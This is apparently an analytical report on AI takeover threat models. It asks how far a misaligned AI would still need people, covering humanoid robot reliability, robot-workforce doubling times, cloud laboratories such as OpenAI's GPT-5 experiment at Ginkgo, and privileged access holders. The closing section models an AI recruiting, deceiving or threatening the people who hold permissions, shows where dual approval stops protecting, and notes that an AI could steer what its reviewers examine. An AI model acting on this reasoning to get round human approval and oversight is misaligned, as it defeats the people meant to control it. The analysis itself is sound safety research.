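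Small manufacturers might explain some of the rest. Counterpoint attributes 86 percent of shipments to the five largest makers, all Chinese, which leaves about 3,000 robots for everyone else. Fortune (2026) reported that China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025. If Counterpoint is right about the top five, the others would have had to ship about 21,000 robots, or roughly 150 each, to reach the committee's total. That is possible, but Liao points out that the committee did not disclose how it counted, and it used the number as evidence that the industry had reached full rollout. Counterpoint's figure is safer to use because it includes a breakdown by company.

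### Robots at work

Shipments are a poor measure of how much human work robots have taken over. In Counterpoint's breakdown, more than 60 percent of the robots went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 19 percent went to service and guidance, which includes jobs in shops. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots in the first half of the year. In an earlier review, IDC (2026) found an even higher share in similar uses, with more than 85 percent of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

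*The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites an estimate that Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, gave Bloomberg in October 2026. Zhou said that customers had installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that the number actually working was in the low thousands. Most of the rest were for entertainment. This is one executive's estimate, but Counterpoint's breakdown gives a similar order of magnitude. The report also says that Helen Fang of the bank HSBC is more optimistic and attributes about half of Chinese demand to factories.

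A robot in a factory may not be replacing a worker. In January 2026 Elon Musk told analysts that Tesla was not using its Optimus humanoids in its factories "in a material way" and that they were there mainly to learn, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*. When Tesla reported its second-quarter results, it had still not disclosed any verified Optimus robots from its new production line, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Robots that do productive work tend to be slow. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people.

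The American company Agility Robotics has had to publish more than its rivals because it was preparing to list its shares. Its humanoid, Digit, mostly carries plastic crates in warehouses and factories. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, used the company's filing with the US securities regulator to report that Agility had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025. Its robots had logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, about as many as 32 full-time workers put in over a year.

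Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026. Agility plans to rent out its next model for about $8,500 a month, so three or four robots would bring in that much in six months. At its best-known site, a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes since 2024. Agility lists three robots there. A person working full time and moving one tote a minute would move 100,000 in about ten months. GXO's chief executive says GXO has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years.

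Agility also advertises more than $300 million in orders. GeekWire reported that these come from a single contract for 1,000 robots, which depends on Agility meeting milestones. Nexithon Technologies adds that the customer is a related party and that Agility has built only about ten robots of that model.

### How often robots fail

The most advanced robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and produces movements it has learned from human demonstrations. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, says such robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data.

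For familiar tasks, several companies have published results from real production lines.

| Robot and task | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, fitting nuts on a car assembly line | 3 hours | 90.2% success |
| PIABOT G2, making a seat-belt component | 8 hours | 2,283 tasks without an error |
| Agility's Digit, moving totes at GXO | not published | about 98% accuracy "while on-task" |
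| Figure, loading parts at BMW | over 1,250 hours in 11 months | over 90,000 parts |

New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* lists the Xiaomi result from March 2026, in which two robots worked at 76 seconds per cycle. If each cycle was one attempt, they failed about once every 13 minutes. That may be good enough for a trial, but someone has to stand nearby to deal with failures.

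PIABOT's run, which Nexithon Technologies reports, looks far better, but eight hours without an error can't establish how long the robot would run before its first one. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in n attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 2,283 attempts, that is about one failure in 760, or one every 2.7 hours at the speed of the trial. Figure's numbers, which Interesting Engineering reports, come from the company and are counts of parts rather than failures. Nexithon Technologies found that no company publishes the share of tasks in which a person has to step in, which is the most important number for estimating how many workers would still be needed.

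Small differences in success rates have large effects on staffing. At Xiaomi's pace, a robot that succeeded 99 percent of the time would fail about every two hours, and one that succeeded 99.99 percent of the time would fail about every nine days. A travelling crew might be able to look after one of the more reliable robots. But a site with 100 of them would have a failure about every two hours, so it could run unattended only if the robots could also fix most of their own mistakes.

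All these trials consist of one movement repeated many times, whereas the people who remain in a highly automated plant mostly deal with unusual events. According to *Media Monitor*, the Californian startup Physical Intelligence has reported early signs that its π0.7 model can combine skills it learned separately. In one test, the robot almost managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task the company hadn't trained it to do. That is a real advance on machines that only repeat what they have seen, but finding and replacing a cracked valve is much harder. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) also cites executives who say that humanoids struggle when a task departs from their programmed routines.

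### Machines that do one job

An AI could replace some workers with other kinds of robots without waiting for humanoids. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) cites MERICS figures showing that China produced 556,000 industrial robots and 12,800 humanoids in 2025, or about 43 industrial robots for every humanoid. Most of the industrial robots are fixed in place and do a single job, such as assembly or sorting.

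Some specialised machines now do maintenance as well. Tao and Zhang describe a robot from the Chinese company Robot++ that clings to steel tanks with magnets, grinds the coating off the welds and tests them for defects. A company engineer said this takes four days for a large spherical tank instead of 15 days to a month, and requires no scaffolding. The robot maker X-Humanoid says its machines already inspect electrical cabinets for China's State Grid in several provinces. Fortune reports that state-owned companies placed many of China's 2025 humanoid orders, partly for power plants and data centres, though these orders may reflect industrial policy as much as usefulness.

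These machines reduce the amount of work at a site more than they reduce the on-site minimum. Somebody presumably still has to bring the climbing robot to the tank and repair any faults it finds. Lee expects the same pattern elsewhere. In Cotra and Lee, he argues that a simple robot is already cheaper and tougher than a humanoid for most tasks, so it makes commercial sense to pair the simple robot with a person who brings the parts or unloads the truck.

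Driverless vehicles also show how long the last few percent can take. Lee recalls that ten years ago the software of Waymo, Google's sister company, handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99 percent would take. Waymo now has a working service, but Lee expects that it will need years more to build cars and win regulators' approval before most taxis are driverless. He also cites Starship, whose small delivery robots carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. Six years ago he thought they were about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that repairs and thin profits held them back.

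### Control or hardware

Cotra and Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, think robots mainly lack good control. Lee and the roboticist Rodney Brooks put more weight on the body, meaning hands, touch, durability and repair.

Cotra compares humanoid robots to self-driving cars, where the vehicle was ready long before the software. If she is right, an AI that learned to control robots well could use the bodies factories already make, and would be limited mainly by how many it had. She admits that poor hands could also be a limit, and would like to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If someone could, the obstacle is cost rather than missing knowledge, and cost usually falls as production grows.

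Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job would have the skills to operate machinery, because some of those jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program each movement. Machines can do skilled work when people control them remotely. Operators have used them to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have used them to perform operations. Binder adds that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

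The remote-control examples are the best evidence in this case because they separate the two explanations. If a person can do a job through a robot's arms, the arms are good enough for that job and only the control is missing. Recent systems that fold laundry with simple grippers, after learning from people who operated the robots remotely, support the same conclusion. The amputees are weaker evidence, since many of them still have one natural hand. Surgical robots and submersibles are expensive machines with maintenance crews, so they don't show whether a cheap robot would survive years of ordinary work.

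Lee's first objection is about touch. A human hand has a great many sensors, and picking something up without crushing it requires the right force. In the debate, Clara Collier summarised Brooks's view that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record the signals people use when they handle things. If he is right, the control problem and the hardware problem overlap, because software can't learn from data that no sensor collects. Collier also gave the usual reply that robots could use different senses, much as self-driving cars use laser scanners to make up for cameras that see less well than the human eye.

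Lee's second objection is about wear. The human body, he says, can work for decades and heals when it is cut, while a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Agility's prices suggest that robots have moved past this stage but remain expensive to maintain. Customers who buy the next Digit will pay about $200,000 for the robot and $36,000 a year, or 18 percent of the purchase price, for software and maintenance. Agility assumes each robot will last five years, which nobody can know yet because only about ten have been built.

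Not all prominent sceptics agree with Lee. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, said in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful, according to *Media Monitor*. He agrees with Cotra that control is the obstacle, but is far less hopeful that current methods will remove it. Jonathan Hurst of Agility says that making a robot move like a person is much harder than making it look like one, and he doesn't think more training data will solve the problem. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, says companies have to lower costs and improve dexterity.

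The evidence favours Cotra and Binder on light, indoor handling and Lee on durability. Whether control or hardware is the main obstacle affects how much warning people would get. If it is control, one software update could make tens of thousands of existing robots useful within days. Hardware improvements would spread more slowly, because a part such as a better elbow motor has to be installed in each robot, and the factories that make it take time to build. Lee concedes that better control and better hardware can partly substitute for each other. He says very cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

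### How fast robots could build more robots

Forethought and Binder each estimate that a robot workforce could double about every year once AI can do human cognitive work, including controlling robots.

Forethought makes two estimates. In the first, it treats all of American manufacturing as a factory that makes more factories. In 2022 the sector used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value were new factories and machines, the capital would double in 5.4 / 2.6, or about 2.1 years. Labour costs and construction delays would lengthen this, but running automated factories day and night would shorten it, and Forethought thinks these effects roughly cancel out. It then guesses that management by very capable AI would make doubling two to four times faster, so that it takes a year or less.

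The second estimate asks how long a humanoid would take to earn its own cost, in these steps:

- an American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year;
- a robot that works around the clock does three times as many hours, and with expert control it is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year;
- a robot costs about $100,000, which it earns back in five months.

Forethought considers a doubling time of five months too short. A robot's current price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled in one year, the new factories would have to pay for themselves in that year, so this part of the cost would be ten times higher. Building factories in a few weeks would also be far more expensive, if it were possible at all. These problems become manageable at a doubling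 time of one to two years. Forethought then halves that time, assuming AI replaces the human office work included in a robot's price, and again gets about a year or less.

The note's conclusion is less firm than this sounds. Its appendix discusses how the real world might differ and ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

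Today's robots fall far short of these assumptions. Suppose a Digit worked around the clock at half the speed of a person, the efficiency MERICS reports for Chinese factories. Its work would be worth $60,000 a year, or $24,000 after Agility's fee for software and maintenance. At a price of $200,000, it would take more than eight years to pay for itself, longer than its expected life. Agility's price includes more than the cost of production, so this comparison overstates the gap. Even so, most of the growth in Forethought's estimate has to come from better control and cheaper robots, neither of which exists yet.

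Wages are also a flawed measure because millions of new robots would drive down the price of physical work, so the $240,000 would not last. Binder avoids this problem by tracking what each industry physically needs instead of what its products are worth.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method, called input-output analysis, in the 1930s. The US government asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and compiles the answers into tables. For aluminium, these might show how much electricity and ore the smelters use. Other tables list each industry's buildings and machines. Binder took the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaced human labour with robots and computer chips, which the economy can make like any other product. Then he used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together while supplying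 one another.

An invented economy shows why the answer is so high. It has 100 units of machines and buildings and makes 100 units of goods a year, after subtracting the materials used up. People consume 80 units, 17 replace worn-out equipment, and 3 are left to expand production. At 3 percent growth a year, the economy doubles in about 23 years. Building more factories would be of little use because nobody would be free to work in them. If robots did the work and nobody consumed anything, the 80 units could also go into expansion. The economy would then grow by 83 percent a year and double in about 14 months.

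Binder's full calculation has the economy doubling in roughly one year, or well under two once he includes the time it takes to build things. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, since they are a small share of total output. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double in closer to two years, and one that reinvested only half its output would take 20 months.

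These rates describe an economy that is already automated. Binder used a separate model with 71 sectors to study the start of the process, when there are hardly any robots and the tools to build them are scarce. In that model, electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. He estimates that robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, because investors would put a lot of money into it.

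The agreement between the two sources is weaker support than it seems. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting the factory-value method, and both sources use American data. Both also assume that the control problem is solved, and neither calculation can show that it will be.

How fast the number of robots grows also depends on how long they last. If factories could double the number every year when none wore out, but robots fail at random after an average life of L years, the doubling time becomes ln 2 / (ln 2 − 1/L) years.

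| Average life of a robot | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| No wear | 1 year |
| 10 years | 1.2 years |
| 5 years | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 3.6 years |
| Under 1.4 years | The number of robots shrinks |

With Agility's five-year life, wear slows growth only moderately. It would slow growth seriously if robots lasted two years, and a workforce would never build up if they broke for good every few months. Lee's concern about wear is therefore decisive only if robots last much less than five years or if repairing them takes up much of the workforce's time.

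### Leaving one task in 20 to people

Binder accepts that machines may not be able to do everything, but argues that this would matter less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because the people who used to do the other 19 tasks could move to the one that remained.

If 95 percent of the work in a 2,000-worker factory were automated, the factory would still need 100 people, so the original staff could run 20 such factories. Staff can't be spread as thinly across small sites that still need someone present at all hours. The table assumes that growth comes from building more sites of the same size, that 95 percent of the work is automated, and that covering one post around the clock takes five people.

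| Workers per site today | People still needed per site | Growth possible with the same staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 20-fold |
| 300 (Meta's planned data centre) | 15 | 20-fold |
| 100 | 5 | 20-fold |
| 22 (Entergy's planned gas plant) | 5 | 4.4-fold |
| 10 | 5 | 2-fold |

Below 100 workers per site, the on-site minimum determines how many are needed, and Binder's factor shrinks. Bigger sites, or sites close enough together to share a crew, would lessen this effect.

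Binder could answer that the extra people can come from other industries, because AI would also free hundreds of millions of office workers, who could staff many gas plants. That is a good answer for an economy in which people cooperate, although the office workers would need training and would have to move to where the plants are.

A hostile AI that expanded its industry twentyfold with the same staff would still need as many people as before. It would depend on them less only if it held back its growth or automated the last tasks. Binder expects engineers to have solved those tasks by the time production has grown twentyfold, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year.

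### From 50,000 to 10 million robots

Suppose there are 50,000 working robots and an AI needs 10 million. That is 200 times as many, or about 7.6 doublings, which would take about eight years at one doubling a year and about 15 at one every two years. If the 10 million robots worked around the clock at half the speed of a person, they would do the work of about 15 million people, which is not far from Cotra's guess for the workforce behind today's AI.

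The starting figure of about 54,000 humanoids by the end of September 2026 is generous, because most of them are not doing useful work. It combines Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* with the firm's counts for 2026.

| Working robots at the start | Doublings to 10 million | One a year | One every 2 years | One every 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
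| 50,000 | 7.6 | 8 years | 15 years | 46 years |
| 5,000 | 11.0 | 11 years | 22 years | 66 years |

Starting with 5,000 requires more than three extra doublings. But if control is the main obstacle, better software could put the idle robots to work and make up most of that difference at once.

Growth could also speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the growth rate started at one doubling a year and doubled after every three doublings, 50,000 robots would become 10 million in about five years, instead of about eight at a constant rate.

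Market forecasts imply similar growth even without AI that can do all cognitive work. Counterpoint expects shipments of just over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, and IDC expects more than 510,000 a year by 2030, so annual shipments would double about every 14 months. Agility hopes to have about 800 of its next model in use in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. That number would double about every year until 2030 and about every 2.7 years after that. Companies and market analysts both have incentives to be optimistic, and these figures don't show how many of the robots would replace a worker.

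Lee's estimate of the manufacturing time is close to Binder's. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Growing from 50,000 robots to 100 million takes 11 doublings, or 11 years at Binder's rate. They disagree mainly about when that growth can begin. Lee says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have since risen rapidly, but most of the robots have so far gone to stages, laboratories and shops. Cotra would also track how good robot hands are, and Lee would track how much robots cost and how easily they can be repaired.

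## Testing whether laboratory work still needs a person

Even if it doubled every year, a robot workforce would take years to replace the people behind today's AI. In many takeover scenarios, the AI avoids that wait by inventing something better. But finding out whether an invention works usually takes physical experiments, so laboratory staff could matter to an AI's plans far more than their small number suggests.

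Yudkowsky once thought an AI would need hardly any human help with laboratory work. In a scenario he published in 2008, an AI orders materials online and finds one person, paid or deceived, to combine them. The helper needs no training and doesn't need to know the purpose. But the role is this small only because the AI already has a working design. An AI that had to learn from failed attempts would need somewhere to run experiments, perhaps for years.

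### From order to result

A cloud laboratory could be the place to test whether laboratory work still needs a person. Its machines run experiments that customers order remotely through software. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks opened one in Boston to outside customers on 2 March 2026, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

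Suppose a customer wants to know how much of a harmless protein, such as the one that makes a jellyfish glow green, a certain liquid mixture will produce. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo Cloud Lab* lists tests of this kind from $39 a sample, with results in 5 to 11 days. A typical order would go roughly like this:

| Step | Software and machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Order | An AI agent checks whether the laboratory can run the test and quotes a price | The customer chooses the question and pays |
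| Approval | Software screens the order | Someone decides what to do about anything it flags |
| Materials | Machines dilute and dispense | Staff prepare ingredients and buy what the laboratory can't make |
| Loading | A track carries plates between machines | Staff load ingredients and plastic plates, and remove used ones |
| Run | Machines mix, incubate and measure the glow | Staff deal with jams, spills and breakdowns |
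| Result | Software returns the data | Staff pack and ship samples, if the service handles any |

The approval step follows general practice among companies that make DNA to order. Smith, Wong and colleagues write in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that each cart holds one instrument, such as an incubator or a liquid dispenser, and a robot arm that moves plates on and off the track.

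Whether a lab ships material to customers depends on its operator. When Ginkgo's service launched, customers sent designs and received data, but Ginkgo neither accepted their samples nor sent any material back, according to LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration*. An AI could use such a service to learn whether a design worked, but anything the machines made would stay in the building.

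At Emerald Cloud Lab, an older American company, customers ship in their samples and design experiments on screen, and Emerald's staff carry them out on automated equipment, according to Lab Manager's *This Lab Allows Scientists to Conduct Experiments Remotely at Any Time*. The company says customers' scientists become five to eight times as productive. Some of that gain comes from handing chores to Emerald's staff, so it doesn't measure how much human work has been eliminated.

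### OpenAI's experiment with Ginkgo

The best-documented test of an AI in a cloud laboratory used the same glowing protein. OpenAI connected GPT-5, a model it released in August 2025, to Ginkgo's machines and set it the goal of making the protein more cheaply. They used cell-free synthesis, which runs the protein-making machinery of cells in a liquid, without living cells. Each round had four steps:

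- GPT-5 proposed mixtures for plates with 384 small wells, usually 78 mixtures per plate with four copies of each;
- software rejected designs that the machines could not carry out;
- the machines combined the ingredients, incubated them, generally for 20 hours, and measured the glow;
- GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round, which took it about an hour.

After six rounds in six months, the cost had fallen to $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent below the lowest published cost of $698. The mixtures also yielded up to 27 percent more protein per litre. Including follow-up tests, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates.

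Smith and colleagues found serious flaws in only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed for the six main rounds. In one, GPT-5 included so many ingredients that the recipe required a negative amount of water. Scientific American reported that Ginkgo's technicians noticed and ran the plate anyway, with slightly more liquid than planned. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well containing only two sugars.

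People did much more than prepare, load and unload materials, the tasks that Smith and colleagues say made up most of the human work. According to the paper's methods, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that the machines followed. When copies of the same mixture gave very different results, staff reformulated some ingredients and tested them by hand. They bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and the cell extract between rounds. An outside company made the DNA in bulk. Staff also retested promising mixtures by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, the format in which the team measured the 40 percent saving.

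It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Results jumped in the fourth round, but by then the staff had improved the DNA and extract, and OpenAI had given the model internet access and the paper reporting the previous record. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still needed experienced operators and that the result covers one protein in one system. The choice of protein also helped, because its green glow is a quick and clear measure of success, which few experiments have.

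### Other AI-run laboratories

Earlier systems also split the work between machines and people. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI scientists, describes a mobile robot chemist that ran experiments for many days in 2020 with almost no human intervention, though without a language model to plan them. Coscientist, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built on GPT-4 and described in 2023, planned and ran chemical reactions on laboratory robots, but people moved the plates from one machine to the next. ChemCrow gave a language model 18 chemistry tools and carried out selected syntheses within a workflow that experts had designed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that such results do not demonstrate a general scientist that can work unattended.

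The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, comes closer to running unattended. It makes and tests new materials, including some for batteries, and its AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next experiments. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the lab works through the night with nobody there, at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. The student can log in from home, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

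An AI could probably do the on-screen part of that job. Someone would still have to clear up spills, but that can usually wait until morning. A stalled experiment wastes only a night's work, unlike a stalled power station, which cuts off everything it supplies. A laboratory may therefore get by with one person on call instead of the five it takes to staff a post around the clock.

The A-Lab also shows that an automated laboratory can be fast and wrong. In 2023 its team reported making dozens of new materials in days. The journal later corrected the paper, after other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that an experiment tests whether something happened, not whether the AI's explanation of it is right. An AI that built one invention on another would have to catch such errors. It could do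 so by running more experiments, so it might need more laboratory time rather than human help.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave the laboratory robot Eve language models and automated reasoning, then used it to study brewer's yeast. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the system finds promising questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. Ross King, the study's senior author, says people are still essential for setting priorities, judging the wider significance of findings and overseeing the ethics. Ginkgo's founders likewise told Michigan Public, in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), that people have to supply the right questions and constraints.

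Setting priorities and providing ethical oversight are important jobs in an honest laboratory. A misaligned AI would have its own priorities and would not need the oversight, so whether people still do these jobs tells us little about how much it would depend on them. A better test is whether it would need people to load and repair equipment and to get new procedures working.

### The customer's scientist and the operator's staff

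This work could do without two groups of people, but so far AI has begun to replace only one, the customers' scientists. They used to choose the experiment, write out the procedure and interpret the result. In the OpenAI experiment, GPT-5 did most of this after people had set the goal and the limits. Ginkgo Bioworks' service now also takes orders from AI agents, and the company says customers can describe a procedure in ordinary language and immediately learn whether its machines can run it.

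The replacement is only partial because cloud laboratories mostly sell procedures that already work. Ginkgo launched with three, and put each through trial runs and biological tests before selling it. Its chief executive, Jason Kelly, explained that earlier cloud laboratories had run into trouble with customers' untested designs. The catalogue has since grown to 14 services, and customers can also assemble a procedure from standard modules. A radically new technology would probably need procedures that no catalogue offers, and somebody would have to get each of them working for the first time.

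AI is learning to do some of that as well. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) tested an AI agent on three simulated laboratories. It produced a valid procedure on the first attempt 97 percent of the time. A simulation leaves out many of the problems that occupied Ginkgo's staff, such as an ingredient that clumps and won't dispense evenly. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on experts' judgement of real laboratory work, and finds that existing agents still fall short of what fully autonomous experiments require.

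The operator's staff are still there in every case. None of these laboratories has published how many people its machines need, so the evidence is indirect. The OpenAI paper has 52 authors, 46 of whom worked at Ginkgo, though many of them may have built equipment that also serves other projects. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* mentions about 50 Ginkgo scientists using more than 50 robots, but those scientists are users, more like customers than maintenance crew. By August 2026 the laboratory had more than 100 robots, according to Ginkgo Bioworks (2026).

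As a rough estimate, each laboratory would need dozens of people, since staffing ten posts day and night would take about 50. The US National Science Foundation is spending about $400 million on a national network of cloud laboratories, which the biotechnology company Asimov says will have 20 linked sites. At 50 people per site, the network would employ 1,000, compared with the 22.6 million people who work in electricity worldwide. A long research programme would need more than Yudkowsky's single helper, but he was right that the number is small. Most of these people would help unwittingly, because loading plates for many customers would be their ordinary job.

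The count leaves out the people who work for suppliers. Laboratories use up enzymes, purified chemicals and plastic plates, which come from staffed factories. An AI could stockpile some of these supplies, but others spoil.

Operators have little financial reason to replace their last few staff. Smith and colleagues note that ingredients and disposable materials, not wages, make up most of the cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory. A company therefore gains more from cheaper chemicals than from a robot that can unpack a delivery. People may keep doing the last tasks until general-purpose robots become cheap for other reasons.

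### What approval adds

Approving an order takes minutes, so automating the rest of the laboratory hardly changes how many people approve orders. Most major companies that make DNA to order already screen both the sequences and the customers, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the US government agency that prepares for health emergencies. *What are the Components of an Effective Biosecurity Customer Screening Protocol?*, from the research organisation Battelle, says the customer check starts with basic facts such as name, institution and address, much as a bank's does. Battelle stresses that a flag is useless unless someone acts on it, by resolving the problem or informing the police.

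These checks make an identifiable person or institution responsible for each order. An AI has no institution of its own, so even if it needed no scientist, it would still depend on someone else's legal standing to place an order.

Approval can also limit what an AI does once an experiment is running. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) proposes that an AI agent choose and interpret measurements within limits approved beforehand, while the laboratory's own systems keep control of the instruments and records. Similarly, the software in Ginkgo's set-up for GPT-5 accepted only listed ingredients in permitted amounts. The model could suggest other ingredients, but staff decided what to buy.

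The value of human review depends on whether people can keep up with the AI. GPT-5 wrote so many notes and suggested so many ingredients that the team asked it to rank its own suggestions. That was a sensible way to save time in a project on a protein that glows green, but if an AI had something to hide, the same approach would let it choose what the reviewers looked at.

Until recently, advanced biology was too difficult for many people to do. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told Michigan Public that AI could change this by letting people with little or no scientific training run experiments. As expertise becomes less of an obstacle, formal checks have to provide more of the protection. Endy thinks the necessary rules are achievable but that governments need to act well before a disaster.

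### Growing machines instead of building them

In Cotra and Lee, Cotra imagines very capable AI systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks it is hard to justify giving this route a very low probability, and that it could make AI self-sufficient sooner than robots would.

Living things show that self-copying machines are possible. A bacterium builds another bacterium out of simple chemicals, and some kinds do it in less than an hour. Machines that doubled even once a day could multiply 200-fold in about eight days, while robots that doubled once a year would take about eight years. Machines that work like cells might also avoid the durability problem Lee raises, since cells, unlike steel, repair themselves.

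An AI would also need its machines to do more than copy themselves. A bacterium can copy itself, but it cannot replace a failed server or mend a power line. The new machines would have to do such work, assemble something that could, or provide energy and computing in a different way. Each of these is a separate invention, and nobody has made any of them.

Lee compares the problem to flight. Aircraft outperform birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably solve the problem eventually, but he thinks it might need a different kind of technology, which could take decades to develop. He and Cotra disagree about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than any person could make such discoveries.

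Part of that disagreement is about how many experiments must be done one after another. The last three rounds of the OpenAI experiment took two months, or about 20 days each. If the machines and materials had always been ready, incubation and analysis would have taken about a day. The numbers of rounds in this table are invented, since nobody knows how many a self-copying machine would require.

| Rounds, each building on the last | At 20 days a round | At one day a round |
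|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 months | 10 days |
| 100 | 5.5 years | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 55 years | 2.7 years |

More robots would let an AI test more designs in each round, but they would not make a cell grow faster. Ginkgo's tests in living bacteria take up to three weeks, so one day per round is optimistic for much of biology. A more intelligent AI could predict results well enough to skip most of the rounds. Cutting 1,000 rounds to 10 would shrink Lee's decades to months, even at the pace of the OpenAI experiment. But GPT-5 needed six rounds to improve a recipe that scientists had already studied for years, which is a much easier problem than inventing a new kind of machine.

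An AI on this route would still need people at first to stock its laboratories and repair the equipment. It would need far fewer people than an AI that had to run the whole chip industry, and if the research succeeded, they could be among the last people it needed.

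## Finding which systems still require a trusted person

The person who approves an order at a cloud laboratory may spend only a few minutes on it, but the machines stay idle until they approve it. Power grids, armies and AI companies also have people whose approval is required for certain actions. An AI with enough robots and electricity could still be unable to open a switch on the grid, because the control system accepts that command only from certain people.

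People with such privileged access supply one or more of these things:

- a credential, which identifies its holder to a system, such as a password or an account with special rights;
- a physical presence in a place that guards or locks close to most people;
- an authorising decision, which is a yes or no that the rules reserve for a particular person.

| What the person supplies | AI company | Power grid | Armed forces |
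|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | An engineer's account that can change a training run | An operator's account that can open and close switches | An analyst's login to a classified network |
| Physical presence | A technician inside the server hall | A crew member at a locked substation | A maintainer in a weapons store |
| Authorising decision | An executive's approval to release a model | A manager's decision to cut off one district to save the rest | A commander's order to fire |

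Software can use a credential as well as a person can, so an organisation could give one to an AI agent today. Replacing the technician or the maintainer takes a robot that can do the job, and someone has to let it in. Authorising an action takes no manual skill and very little time. A person still does it because a law, a contract or a company policy requires it, and whoever made that rule can usually change it.

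### How many hold a permission, and how many must agree

Few people hold the most powerful permissions, because each extra holder could make a mistake or take a bribe. An analyst therefore needs to know how many people hold each permission and how many of them must agree before anyone can use it.

Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of successfully recruiting, deceiving or threatening each person who holds a permission, and that these chances are independent. If n people hold the permission and each can act alone, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If two must agree, the chance that at least two would help is 1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

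| People who hold the permission | One can act alone | Two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 1 percent figure is invented, but the pattern is useful. A second signature gives a lot of protection when ten people hold a permission and almost none when a thousand do. The table overstates the danger because in practice an AI would not know which people would help, and someone it wrongly approached could alert the security team. But the table also understates the danger, because the chances are not independent, and a lie that fools one administrator may fool the rest.

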